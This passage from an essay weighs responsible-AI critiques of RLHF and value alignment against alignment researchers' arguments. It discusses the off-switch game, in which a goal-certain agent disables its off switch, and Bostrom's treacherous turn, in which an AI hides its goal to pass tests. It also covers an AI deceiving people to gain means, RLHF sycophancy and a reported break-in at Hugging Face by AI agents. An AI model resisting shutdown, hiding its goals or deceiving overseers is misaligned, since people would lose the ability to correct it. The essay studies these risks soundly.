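Helpfulness can also conflict with honesty. A model that writes "I'm sorry" is pleasant to use, but the critics think the phrase misleads people by implying feelings it lacks. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user over a correct one, so RLHF can reward flattery. In another experiment, models did much worse at simple arithmetic when a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446.

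Conflicts between the goals don't show that the goals are bad. A good doctor has to balance kindness and honesty, and nobody concludes that doctors should give up either. But a doctor can explain how she balanced them. RLHF spreads that decision over thousands of small choices by different raters, and nobody has to state or defend it.

The critics are less convincing about honesty. Askell's team wanted an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims 80 per cent confidence. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues go too far when they reply that language models cannot introspect, so that "I'm not sure" is only a likely piece of text. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before the later stages of training, which included RLHF, and matched it less closely afterwards. If this is typical, models do carry useful information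 about their own uncertainty, and the critics would have a better argument against RLHF if they said that training models to please raters damages that information.

### Safety outside the model

Dobbe's influence is clearest in the paper's objection that RLHF treats safety as a property of the model alone. Raters judge an answer in isolation, but the harm it does depends on who reads it and what happens next. For example, if a chatbot states the normal adult dose of a painkiller, a nurse with the patient's chart can use it safely, but a tired parent might act on the same answer and give that dose to a baby.

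The paper borrows the phrase "the curse of flexibility" from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. She means that software can do so many things that nobody can specify what it should do and what it must never do. Engineers can list most of the ways a lift might fail, because it only goes up and down. A chatbot may draft a contract or comfort a widower, so no comparable list is possible.

The critics therefore want the institutions around an AI system, and the process for making decisions about it, designed together with the software. They welcome a newer version of RLHF in which evaluators see an answer's later consequences before judging it. They also want developers to stop building "overly large" general-purpose models and to prefer smaller ones with limited purposes, a preference Dignum shares. They want researchers to stop describing the most advanced models as having inherently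 dangerous capabilities.

The critics are right that context matters, but so does the model. A general-purpose chatbot serves millions of people in places that no institution supervises. If a parent asks about a painkiller at two in the morning, the only safeguard may be that the model asks how old the patient is. The advice about dangerous capabilities has also aged badly. Careless conditions helped the OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026, but weaker models would probably have lacked the skill to do it.

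*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, called value alignment "an impossible task, if seen from a purely technical point of view". The 2025 version softens this, calling value alignment "misconceived" when approached in a mostly technical way. The later wording is easier to defend because it allows for RLHF as one safeguard among several.

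Whatever the training method, the school would still object to value alignment on the grounds that people disagree about values, that preferences are not values, that the company decides whose preferences count, and that the word "aligned" protects the company from scrutiny.

### People disagree about values

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that no set of values is at once universal, uncontroversial and detailed enough to train a model on. Values also change, so a trained model at best reflects what some people thought at one time, and somebody has to decide when it needs updating. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises a similar problem for crowdsourcing moral judgements, and treats RLHF as an attempt to improve on that method.

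RLHF can remove disagreement among raters from a model's answers. Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague who pads his expenses. Answer A says to talk to him first, and answer B says to tell the manager. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A, so the reward model scores A about 0.41 points higher. Suppose also that the original model gave each answer half the time, and that developers set the weight of the penalty for departing from that model to 0.1. The standard formula then makes the odds in favour of A 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The trained model gives A 98 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of the raters preferred B. With a weight of 1, it would give A 60 per cent of the time, but it would also keep more of the original model's faults.

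Alignment researchers have admitted for years that disagreement over values is a problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues that cites Dobbe's earlier work, lists the question of whose values to encode as a fundamental problem of alignment, one that better raters or a better reward model would not solve.

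Some critics conclude that alignment is impossible. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who combines the point about disagreement with one about evidence. Developers observe only a finite amount of behaviour, which is compatible with infinitely many kinds of future misbehaviour. Arvan's argument rules out certainty about a model, but people can have good reasons to trust something without being certain about it. Any number of safe test flights is compatible with a crash on the next one, and people still have good reasons to fly.

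The best answer to the objection is by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical part, how to make a system follow certain values, and a normative part, which values it should follow. Gabriel thinks the two affect each other. For instance, a program that maximises a reward fits more easily with a morality that maximises happiness than with one that forbids certain acts outright.

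On the normative part of alignment, Gabriel thinks researchers should look for principles that people with different values can accept as fair. Neighbours who disagree about God, for example, can still agree that nobody should play the drums after midnight. He does not think researchers should look for the true moral theory and build it into machines, because even if someone found it, many reasonable people would remain unconvinced and would have it imposed on them. In this sense, he writes, the problem of alignment is "political not metaphysical".

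Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons, as they do with some human rights. A review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Gabriel also cites a set of principles that Dignum herself helped write, as part of a group led by Floridi. But he concedes that people mean different things by "fairness", that companies wrote many of the codes, and that Africa and much of Latin America had little part in them. He thinks it may be too early to speak of a consensus.

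His second way comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off most.

The remaining way is to combine people's views by calculation or voting, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose three raters rank three answers from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model has to give each answer a single score, so it cannot represent this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, as if the raters had no preference, although each had a clear ranking. Gabriel sees more promise in discussion followed by a vote, because people then have a reason to regard the result as legitimate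 even if they lost.

This answers the objection in its simple form. People who disagree deeply already live under common laws, so disagreement alone doesn't make fair principles impossible. But these are procedures developers could use, and ordinary RLHF uses none of them. Principles that everybody accepts may also be too general to settle what to do about the colleague's expenses. A chatbot can avoid choosing by explaining both options, but an agent that handles expense claims has to either report him or not.

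### Preferences are not values

RLHF relies on the assumption that a rater's choice between two answers shows what the rater values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li 2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, notes that philosophers increasingly doubt this. There are also practical reasons for doubt. Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji found that evaluators rated answers containing factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, even though the evaluators presumably value truth more than grammar.

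A comparison also leaves out how strongly people feel and why. If 60 raters find joke A slightly funnier than joke B and 40 find A deeply insulting, the reward model still ranks A higher. Edelman and colleagues make a related point about reasons. Someone who puts work before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. When two groups disagree about free speech, they can argue about truth, dignity and safety, but a list of preferences records only that they differ.

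Gabriel had already distinguished six things that a system might align with. They would differ, for example, if a man who had recently had a heart attack told his AI shopping assistant to order something nice and cheap for dinner.

| The system aligns with | What it orders | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| His instructions | The cheapest item with "nice" in its description | People rarely say exactly what they want |
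| His intentions | A tasty, inexpensive meal | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful |
| The preferences his behaviour reveals | The fried chicken he buys most Fridays | People often choose things that are bad for them |
| The preferences he would have if rational and informed | What he would pick after understanding his cardiologist's advice | Well-informed people can still want to harm themselves or others |
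| His interests | Whatever is best for his health and well-being | What is good for him may be unfair to somebody else |
| Values | A good meal, without the voucher he copied from a neighbour | People disagree about what is right |

Gabriel sees further problems with relying on preferences. The same behaviour can have different explanations, since a man may buy chicken because he loves it or because the shop is next to his bus stop. People who have had little all their lives may learn to want little, so a system that satisfied their preferences would leave them with less than they deserve. Studying what people choose also cannot show what is right, because people can be wrong. Gabriel would let a system follow a person's wishes within limits set by principles that others can accept.

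Alignment research has mostly continued to use preferences. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most used preferences instead of defining values. They had assumed that papers would define values, and only began checking whether they did after reading a few. The reviewers collected the papers by looking for work that cited four influential studies, including Christiano's from 2017 and Bai's from 2022. Because these studies are about training models on human feedback, papers citing them were likely to rely on preferences. The result describes this branch of alignment well, but it is weaker evidence about the rest.

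Edelman and colleagues propose to replace preferences with "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. A system could then tell a lasting value from an impulse or an addiction. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical and that few people have built anything with it. Their proposal also brings back the problem of disagreement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a value. For example, a philosopher might see a man's devotion to his football club as a mere taste, while the man sees it as the centre of his life.

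The objection is correct about RLHF as developers usually practise it, and many alignment researchers agree, but it does not show that alignment itself is a mistake. Preferences are still evidence of values, and the problem is treating them as a complete account of those values.

### The company decides whose preferences count

A company that uses RLHF chooses the raters, writes their instructions, sets the penalty and decides when to train the model again. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that raters have a reason to guess what their employers want, and that most of those employers are American or at least Western. A rater in Nairobi may think an answer disrespectful to the elderly but approve it because she expects the client to like it. The critics add that raters often do insecure, badly paid work, and that some have used language models to do it for them. When the company replaces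 raters with another model, this limited human influence shrinks further.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives this objection a theoretical basis. He borrows from economics the idea of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. For example, a homeowner who hires an estate agent is a principal. The agent may push for a quick sale at a low price, and the owner may not know enough about the market to notice.

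LaCroix argues that an AI system can be misaligned with people in three ways. Its formal objective can differ from what they really want, they can lack information about what it does, or it can serve some people at the expense of others. Improving one of these doesn't guarantee improvement in the others. He applies this to software that predicts crime from past arrests. Arrest records show where police made arrests, which is not the same as where people committed crimes. Residents know little about how the software works and have the least power to correct it, although they bear most of the consequences. For LaCroix, the right question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it.

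This is very close to the responsible-AI school's own position. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, and that affected people need ways to contest a system's objectives. But alignment researchers would dispute his claim that an AI system's only "values" are the ones people program into it, since training may produce behaviour that nobody wrote into an objective. Treating everyone affected as a principal also raises a problem. An estate agent's decisions affect the buyer, but the agent works for the seller, and the law protects the buyer by other means, such as punishing false statements about the house. The residents in LaCroix's example may need that kind of protection more than they need to be the software's principals.

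Edelman, Gabriel and colleagues want to align institutions along with AI systems. They describe how a social media user's wish for connection becomes a measure of engagement, then a count of daily users, and finally quarterly revenue. A recommendation system could follow its company's intentions perfectly and still keep people scrolling against their own deeper goals. They propose full-stack alignment, which means designing AI systems and the companies, markets and regulators around them to respond to what people value.

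Edelman and colleagues' diagnosis is convincing, but their remedy depends on power as well as understanding. They emphasise that each institution loses information about what people value. Yet a platform may know that its users regret the time they spend scrolling, and still keep them scrolling because it sells advertisements. A richer description of their values would change little unless users, competitors or a regulator could make the company act on it.

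Companies have experimented with giving the public a say. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on them, and Anthropic trained a test model on the resulting principles. This is roughly what Gabriel had in mind. But Anthropic decided whom to ask and how to turn the votes into training, and it was not obliged to use the test model in its products.

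So none of the answers resolves this objection. But it is an objection to letting the company choose the model's values, and a company that did no alignment work would still be choosing them. Its model would reflect the values most common in the training text, which the company also chose.

### Calling a model aligned

The last objection is that describing a model as "aligned" moves scrutiny away from the company that made it. According to Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, RLHF makes this easier because outsiders can see so little of it. The public usually doesn't know who the raters were or what they had to look for, and companies change their models without notice. If a chatbot gives contemptuous answers about a religion, it is much simpler to call the model misaligned than to find out whether the fault lies with the raters, their instructions, the reward model or a later adjustment.

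The European Parliament uses Anthropic's language models to give people access to its archives. Smart and colleagues report that it relied on Anthropic's claim that Constitutional AI had aligned the models with human values, though no independent party had evaluated the method. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a written list of principles. The account rests on earlier work by Kris Shrishak, who co-wrote the paper, and the Parliament may have had other reasons for its choice. Even so, the case illustrates the danger, because the Parliament seems to have accepted a claim about the model instead of questioning the company.

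Discussions of alignment can still address human responsibility. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, count biased algorithms as "social value misalignment", including face-analysis software that performs worse for women and for people who are not white. They also hold that designers bear some responsibility for the values their technology promotes. But the term "alignment" doesn't identify who is responsible, and Dignum makes the same complaint about headlines on AI "taking control".

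A claim of alignment can even increase scrutiny. Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars as clean, which made things much worse for the company when road tests showed they were not. Buyers and regulators could hold the company to its claim because outsiders could measure the exhaust. Alignment is much harder to measure, and calling a system "aligned" will mostly serve as advertising until someone independent tests it against a stated standard.

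LaCroix's question about whom a system is aligned for would help here if buyers ask it. An official choosing an archive assistant could ask which documents it tends to miss, whose interests that affects, and who outside the company has checked.

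## Why alignment researchers treat the machine's behaviour as a problem in itself

Alignment researchers can accept most of these objections. Companies do choose whose preferences count, and they often use "aligned" as advertising. But alignment researchers worry most about a system that does something nobody wanted, not even the company that built it, and keeps doing it after people notice. Deciding whose values the system should follow doesn't help if nobody can make it follow them.

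### Harm without a will

As a schoolboy in the 1980s, Johan Wästlund wrote a short program that played five-in-a-row, a game like noughts and crosses on a larger board. It gave each empty square points for how well a move there would extend its own line or block its opponent's, and played in the square with the most points, without looking ahead. His classmates wondered how a computer could want to win, or know what they were planning. Wästlund, now a mathematician at Chalmers, knew that his points system had produced both impressions. He told the story in a letter to a journalist about why he takes AI risk seriously. His colleague Häggström reproduced the letter in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra* (2026).

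Dignum could cite this story too, because the program wanted nothing. But its opponents still lost, and they would have predicted its moves best by assuming that it was trying to win. When alignment researchers say that a system has a goal, they usually mean only that it behaves in this way, pushing towards some outcome and adjusting when something gets in the way.

In July 2024, Bengio answered sceptics in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He thinks the danger depends on what a system can do and what goals it pursues, and has little to do with consciousness. He also doubts that existing laws and companies' self-interest are enough protection. Companies already exploit gaps between a law's wording and its purpose, and a system cleverer than any lawyer could find more such gaps, including in its own instructions.

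Dignum comes close to agreeing that a machine can cause harm without having a will of its own. In her September essay, she says the realistic trigger for a disaster is a legitimate task that runs out of control. Her example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, though no trading program had a crash as its goal. She thinks unsupervised agents running a power grid or a supply chain could fail in the same way. She and the alignment researchers disagree about whether supervision would still work on a much more capable system.

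Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the basic case for an existential risk in three claims:

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world.
2. People could build one in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless they make sure that its goals match human values, it may develop very different goals and put those ahead of human welfare.

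He supports the first claim by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so it would be strange if human intelligence were the maximum. The second claim is a forecast, and he grants that it is delicate. The third rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. He adds that very few possible goals give human welfare any priority.

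The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a machine clever enough to take over the world could also work out that killing people for the sake of paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values. He seems to be right, since a confidence trickster knows that his victims think fraud is wrong and uses that knowledge to decide what to tell them.

The point about the number of possible goals is weaker. Developers train models on human writing and then on human judgements, which ought to make some goals much more likely than others. Häggström himself says the theory is not "written in stone the way a mathematical theorem is".

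In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow a model rather than design it, so nobody can say what it will pursue in new circumstances. Their main comparison is between training and evolution, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes. A taste for sweet food helped with that, but people now drink diet cola and use contraception. A model that learned to please its trainers might likewise prefer something else once it had other options.

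The comparison with evolution shows that training for one thing can produce another. It doesn't show that the result would be deadly. It also doesn't show that the result is inevitable, because evolution had no engineers to test each generation and correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can't learn enough about a powerful system by testing a weak one, and that humanity would not survive the first serious mistake with a powerful one. Many other alignment researchers share their worry but are less certain.

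### Two uses of King Midas

Alignment researchers and their responsible-AI critics both use the story of King Midas to discuss AI. He wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

Russell describes the alignment problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). If engineers leave something out of a machine's fixed objective, the machine pursues the faulty objective as hard as it would have pursued the right one.

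Dignum tells it as a warning about missing limits, and she treats the paperclip maximiser the same way. The maximiser is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and that uses up everything, including people, to do it. Dignum calls it a thought experiment about specification, in the tradition of the trolley problem, and not a prediction. She describes it as a design failure that software engineers and agent researchers dealt with long ago.

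She is right that nobody should read it as a forecast. But Bostrom's machine does two things wrong. It pursues a goal that omits nearly everything people care about, and it foresees that people will try to stop it and acts to prevent them. Norms deal with the first problem much better than the second.

Researchers who study norms distinguish two ways to make agents comply. The organiser of an online auction can make a breach impossible, for example by having the software reject any bid larger than the buyer's deposit. Or the organiser can allow breaches and punish them, by expelling buyers who don't pay. Either method requires someone to anticipate the breach, and the organiser to be stronger than the agent. An auction meets both conditions, because the organiser runs the software and a bidding program can't rewrite it or persuade the staff to make an exception.

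In Ovid's version, Midas begs the god to take the gift back, and the god tells him to wash it off in a river. Dignum's reading fits this version well because the wish was careless but somebody in charge could still undo it, whereas alignment researchers fear giving a machine a goal that nobody can undo.

### Dividing ninety units

A small calculation illustrates the disagreement between them. A town council asks an AI agent to divide 90 units of money between roads (a), schools (b) and drains (c). The benefit to the town is √a + √b + √c. Because of the square roots, the first units spent on anything help more than later ones, so the best division is 30 units each, which gives a benefit of about 16.4.

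The council's instructions mention only roads. The table shows what the agent does with that goal, with various rules added, and with a different kind of goal.

| What guides the agent | Roads | Schools | Drains | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full formula | 30 | 30 | 30 | 16.4 |
| Roads only | 90 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Roads only, but schools get at least 30 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Roads only, but schools and drains get at least 20 each | 50 | 20 | 20 | 16.0 |
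| Roads and schools, and an even chance that drains matter | 40 | 40 | 10 | 15.8 |

Dignum would probably conclude that rules work. One rule raised the total from 9.5 to 13.2, and the drains got nothing because nobody wrote a rule for them. The council should write that rule, and should answer to anybody whose cellar floods in the meantime. Even two rough minimums of 20 recover almost all the lost welfare, and nobody has to agree on a formula for what the town values.

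An alignment researcher would focus on the drains budget falling to zero. With the schools protected, the agent took all the money for drains because there was no other money left to take. Russell has for years described this pattern, in which a system that optimises some of the things people care about will often push the rest to extremes. A town has far more than three things to protect, and most of them have no rule because nothing has ever threatened them. Prothom Alo reports an example in which Russell imagines a future AI removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, which no council has a rule against.

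A defender of norms could offer something better than a longer list of rules: the council could forbid the agent to move any money without permission, which would protect the drains without naming them. Careful organisations already control access to their computers this way, but it makes the agent less useful. If the money started out as 60 for roads, 20 for schools and 10 for drains, an agent that could move nothing would leave the total at 15.4. Each new permission makes the agent more useful, but also lets it do more damage if its goal is wrong. Companies mostly sell agents on how much they can do without asking.

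The same example shows why capability matters. Suppose the money starts out equally divided and the agent, which still cares only about roads, can move only a limited amount of it.

| Units the agent can move to roads | Total welfare | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.3 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 15.5 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

The goal is equally bad in each row, but the town loses less than 1 per cent to the first agent, which an auditor might easily miss. Doubling the agent's reach from 30 units to 60 makes the loss about seven times as large. Amodei made this point about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In a passage quoted by the American progressive site Common Dreams, he wrote that a swarm with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment "could have caused catastrophic damage".

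A more capable agent might also create more wealth, and the town could gain overall. In this example the agent would have to triple the budget to 270 and spend it all on roads to get back to 16.4. A very capable system might manage that. But the formula lets enough roads make up for having no drains, which would be wrong for something people can't live without, such as oxygen.

The last row of the first table is closest to what Russell wants. The agent isn't sure what matters, so it hedges, and the total is 15.8 although nobody wrote a rule for drains. Even if it gave drains only a one-in-ten chance of mattering, the total would be about 14.1, against 13.4 if it ignored them. But this works only if the agent includes drains among the things that might matter. Neither Russell's method nor Dignum's helps with something nobody has thought of, though a machine that learns from watching people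 may notice things that a committee would forget to write down.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the example is too favourable to both of them, because it assumes that the agent obeys the rule about schools or has the uncertainty its designers intended. That assumption holds for a program in which somebody writes the objective as a line of code. Developers can train a large language model to follow a written instruction, but they can't look inside it to confirm that it will do so in a situation that training didn't cover.

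### Why a system might resist correction

A council that sees the drains failing would normally just stop the agent. Alignment researchers think this might not work, even if the agent fears nothing. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and so does having more money or computing power, or keeping the goal itself unchanged. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

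Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed a version of the problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a plan worth 10 points by its own goal, and that the people who can switch it off mistakenly stop one good plan in ten. The agent can expect 9 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables it. An agent that is certain of its goal and able to disable the switch will therefore do so.

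Now suppose that the agent is designed to do what people want but is uncertain what that is. It assigns a 60 per cent probability to its plan being worth 10 to them, and a 40 per cent probability to the plan harming them, with a value of −20.

- If it disables the switch, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it leaves the switch alone, people stop the plan when it is harmful, and it can expect 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4.

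This agent has a good reason to let people stop it. Russell's proposal rests on this result, one of the few in the debate that show exactly why a machine would accept correction.

The weakness of this approach is that the agent becomes surer of its plan as it learns more about people. With these numbers, once it is more than about 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, it does better to disable the switch. Yudkowsky has made this objection to Russell. Russell could answer that an agent that is rightly 95 per cent sure will seldom do harm. The dangerous case is an agent that is very sure and wrong, perhaps because its picture of what people want leaves out the drains.

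An agent that expected people to correct it might hide its goal until they no longer could. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and Häggström thinks it makes advanced systems increasingly hard to test, because a system hiding its goal could pass the same tests as one with nothing to hide. Dignum disputes what laboratory tests have shown about whether present systems do this.

Dignum would reply that an agent has only the means people give it. Häggström answers that an AI without robots can use people, by paying them or deceiving them about what they are doing. A person would still have granted the access, as Dignum says, but under a false impression. That would not prove that people were in control, just as a clerk's payment on a forged cheque does not prove that the bank was in control.

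### The argument from human frailty

The broader case for Dignum's approach is that people cause AI disasters, so preventing them means dealing with human failings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) puts together a version of this argument from critics' remarks in the press, without attributing it to any particular person. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, but the paper treats the argument fairly.

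By human frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as ignorance, carelessness and selfishness. These failings can affect how people design a system, how they use it and how they regulate it. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So they can reduce the risk in this way.
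4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. Given all this, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Dignum comes close to the first step in her September essay, where she says that the cause of a disaster would be "the lack of accountability and the carelessness of those deploying it", not what the system can do. She would accept the fourth step.

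Swoboda and colleagues think the fifth step is the weakest. People can have good reasons to work on both human failings and takeover scenarios, and they may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter. An operator can't guard against handling a system carelessly without some idea of what the system might do.

Swoboda and colleagues raise a subtler objection to the first step. They imagine researchers who work independently, none of them recklessly, but whose results are dangerous when combined. A defender could reply that combining results without checking is itself a human frailty, as is carelessly delegating research to AI. They accept that this reply has some merit. But if every bad outcome counts as human frailty, the first step is true by definition and amounts only to the advice that people should avoid the mistakes that lead to disaster, without identifying any of them.

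This is a problem for Dignum too. Her argument is strongest when it names a particular decision, as when she traces the nuclear scenario back to a government's decision, which a treaty could forbid. Attributing harm to "carelessness" in general doesn't tell an engineer what to do.

Swoboda and colleagues also worry that people may get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes as they have with other technologies. Human frailty may also be too great to overcome. Leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be badly wrong, which gives little reason to trust human judgement. Swoboda and colleagues still conclude that the argument contains an important truth, because dealing with familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI.

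They also examine a related argument, that people will have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI before it causes the worst harm. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that an AI would depend on people for power and chips until the whole economy ran without them, so it would have good reason to keep them alive. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried about misuse.

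Swoboda and colleagues are much more hopeful about opportunities to intervene before anybody builds a superintelligence than after. Once built, they think, it could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and find resources without human help. But this conclusion follows partly from their definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning. A dangerous system need not have all these abilities. One that was brilliant at hacking but poor at persuading people might be very dangerous and still easy to unplug.

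The opportunities beforehand are ones that Dignum could accept without changing her mind about anything else.

### Knowing who is to blame

The direct reply to Dignum is that knowing who is responsible for a system does not make the system safe. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a Soviet court convicted the plant's director and several of his staff. The convictions did not make the other reactors of the same design safer. Engineers did that by changing the fuel and the control rods, and to do so they had to understand how the reactor behaved at low power.

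Dignum has a good answer, since responsibility also affects what people do before anything goes wrong. If the director of a power station expects to go to prison after an accident, he will probably be more careful, and a company that has to pay for the damage its agents do will spend more on preventing it. The history of Chernobyl also supports her. The first international account mainly blamed the operators, but asking again who was responsible led the same advisory group to give more weight to the reactor's design in 1992.

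But liability can only make a company do what it knows how to do. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, the threat of an enormous fine wouldn't produce one, though it might persuade the company to wait until it had one. And nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone, so liability is weakest in the cases that alignment researchers worry about most.

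The two sides need each other more than they tend to admit. Alignment researchers can study why a system ignores its limits, but they can't force a company to act on their findings. Dignum's institutions could, if somebody could tell them what to require.

### Replies that name Dignum

Few alignment researchers seem to have answered Dignum by name. The clearest case is Häggström, who debated AI takeover with her on a panel in October 2023 and wrote about it on his blog that month. In his 2024 essay he complains that AI ethicists seldom explain why they think the existential risk is negligible, and that when they do, their arguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". He gives the debate with Dignum as a typical example, but he doesn't say in the essay what she argued, so readers can't tell from it whether he was right.

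He also thinks people on Dignum's side of the debate want talk of existential risk to stop. Dignum later denied this of herself in *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* (2026), which she wrote after reacting badly to an interview with the historian Yuval Noah Harari at Davos. She says she doesn't want to silence anybody and is asking influential speakers to be more precise and responsible.

No alignment researcher is known to have replied to her September 2026 essay, though Swedish or Dutch newspapers may have printed a reply. Häggström's other exchanges in the Swedish press that year were with different people. In the online magazine Opulens, he disagreed with Nette Wermeld Enström, and the author Patrik Stigsson then disagreed with him.

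Häggström's replies to sceptics in general do bear on Dignum's views, to varying degrees. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (July 2026), he divided people who worry about AI into two camps. One thinks AI is dangerous because it isn't intelligent enough, and the other because it is rapidly becoming too intelligent. Dignum doesn't fit well into either camp. She says a lot about faulty systems, but the danger she stresses most is that companies answer to nobody, which would be a problem however intelligent their systems were.

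Another of Häggström's replies applies more directly to Dignum. Some sceptics say that AI is only a mass of simple mathematical operations, and he points out that the brain is only a mass of particles. Dignum similarly argues that AI systems have no intentions because they generate outputs to fit statistical patterns and an objective. The comparison with the brain shows that describing a system's parts can't settle what the whole can do. It doesn't show that a language model has intentions, but alignment researchers don't need to show that to treat its behaviour as a problem.

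In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked about 50 researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of control, before 2050. Mathematicians at Chalmers, including Wästlund and Häggström, gave the three highest answers. Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University answered zero, saying that nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can deliberately get round safety measures, hide their intentions or act beyond human control. Häggström replied that the Hugging Face break-in had already shown much of this. He added that the answer would not be zero even without the break-in, because a football team can beat a stronger one without first having clearly shown that it can.

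Dignum's position is more careful than Papapetrou's in one way, because she denies that anybody can put a number on the risk. The football reply therefore doesn't refute her reasoning, but it does count against her essay's title, "No, AI will not kill us all". The title is a prediction, and nobody can know that the probability is zero if it can't be estimated.

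## What each side asks governments to do, and where the proposals meet

Governments already have to decide what to require of AI companies and of the offices that buy their products, so they can't wait for researchers to agree about extinction risk. The responsible-AI school mostly asks for rules about how people use AI, while alignment researchers mostly ask for rules about how companies build the most powerful models.

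### Rules for using AI

The school's main demand, which follows from Dignum's argument, is that whoever deploys an AI system be accountable for it in a way courts can enforce. She and her allies also want the law to ban AI from some decisions. For other decisions, they want a person who can overrule the system, a way for people to appeal, and public bodies that can check what companies and ministries claim.

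The European Union's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, contains a version of most of this. It bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters. It classes others as high-risk, including decisions about who receives public benefits. The agency with the hypothetical fraud model would have to assess the effect on people's rights before using it, keep logs, and give trained staff the power to stop it. Dignum played an early part in this as a member of the European Commission's expert group, which listed human oversight among its seven requirements for AI in 2019.

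Human oversight may be the weakest of these measures. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. In the fraud case, the model wrongly flags 4,950 families. If a caseworker reads every file but accepts the model's decision nine times out of ten, 4,455 of those families still lose their payments, and the agency can claim that a person reviewed each case. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm, and would let the public review that evidence.

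Public bodies can also punish failures. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros over the childcare benefits scandal, but by then the affected families had been in debt for years.

### Rules for building it

Alignment researchers want someone to act before harm occurs. They want outsiders to test the most advanced models, for example by checking whether a model can break into a practice network.

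Many of them also want companies to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The requirement puts the burden of proof on the operator rather than the regulator.

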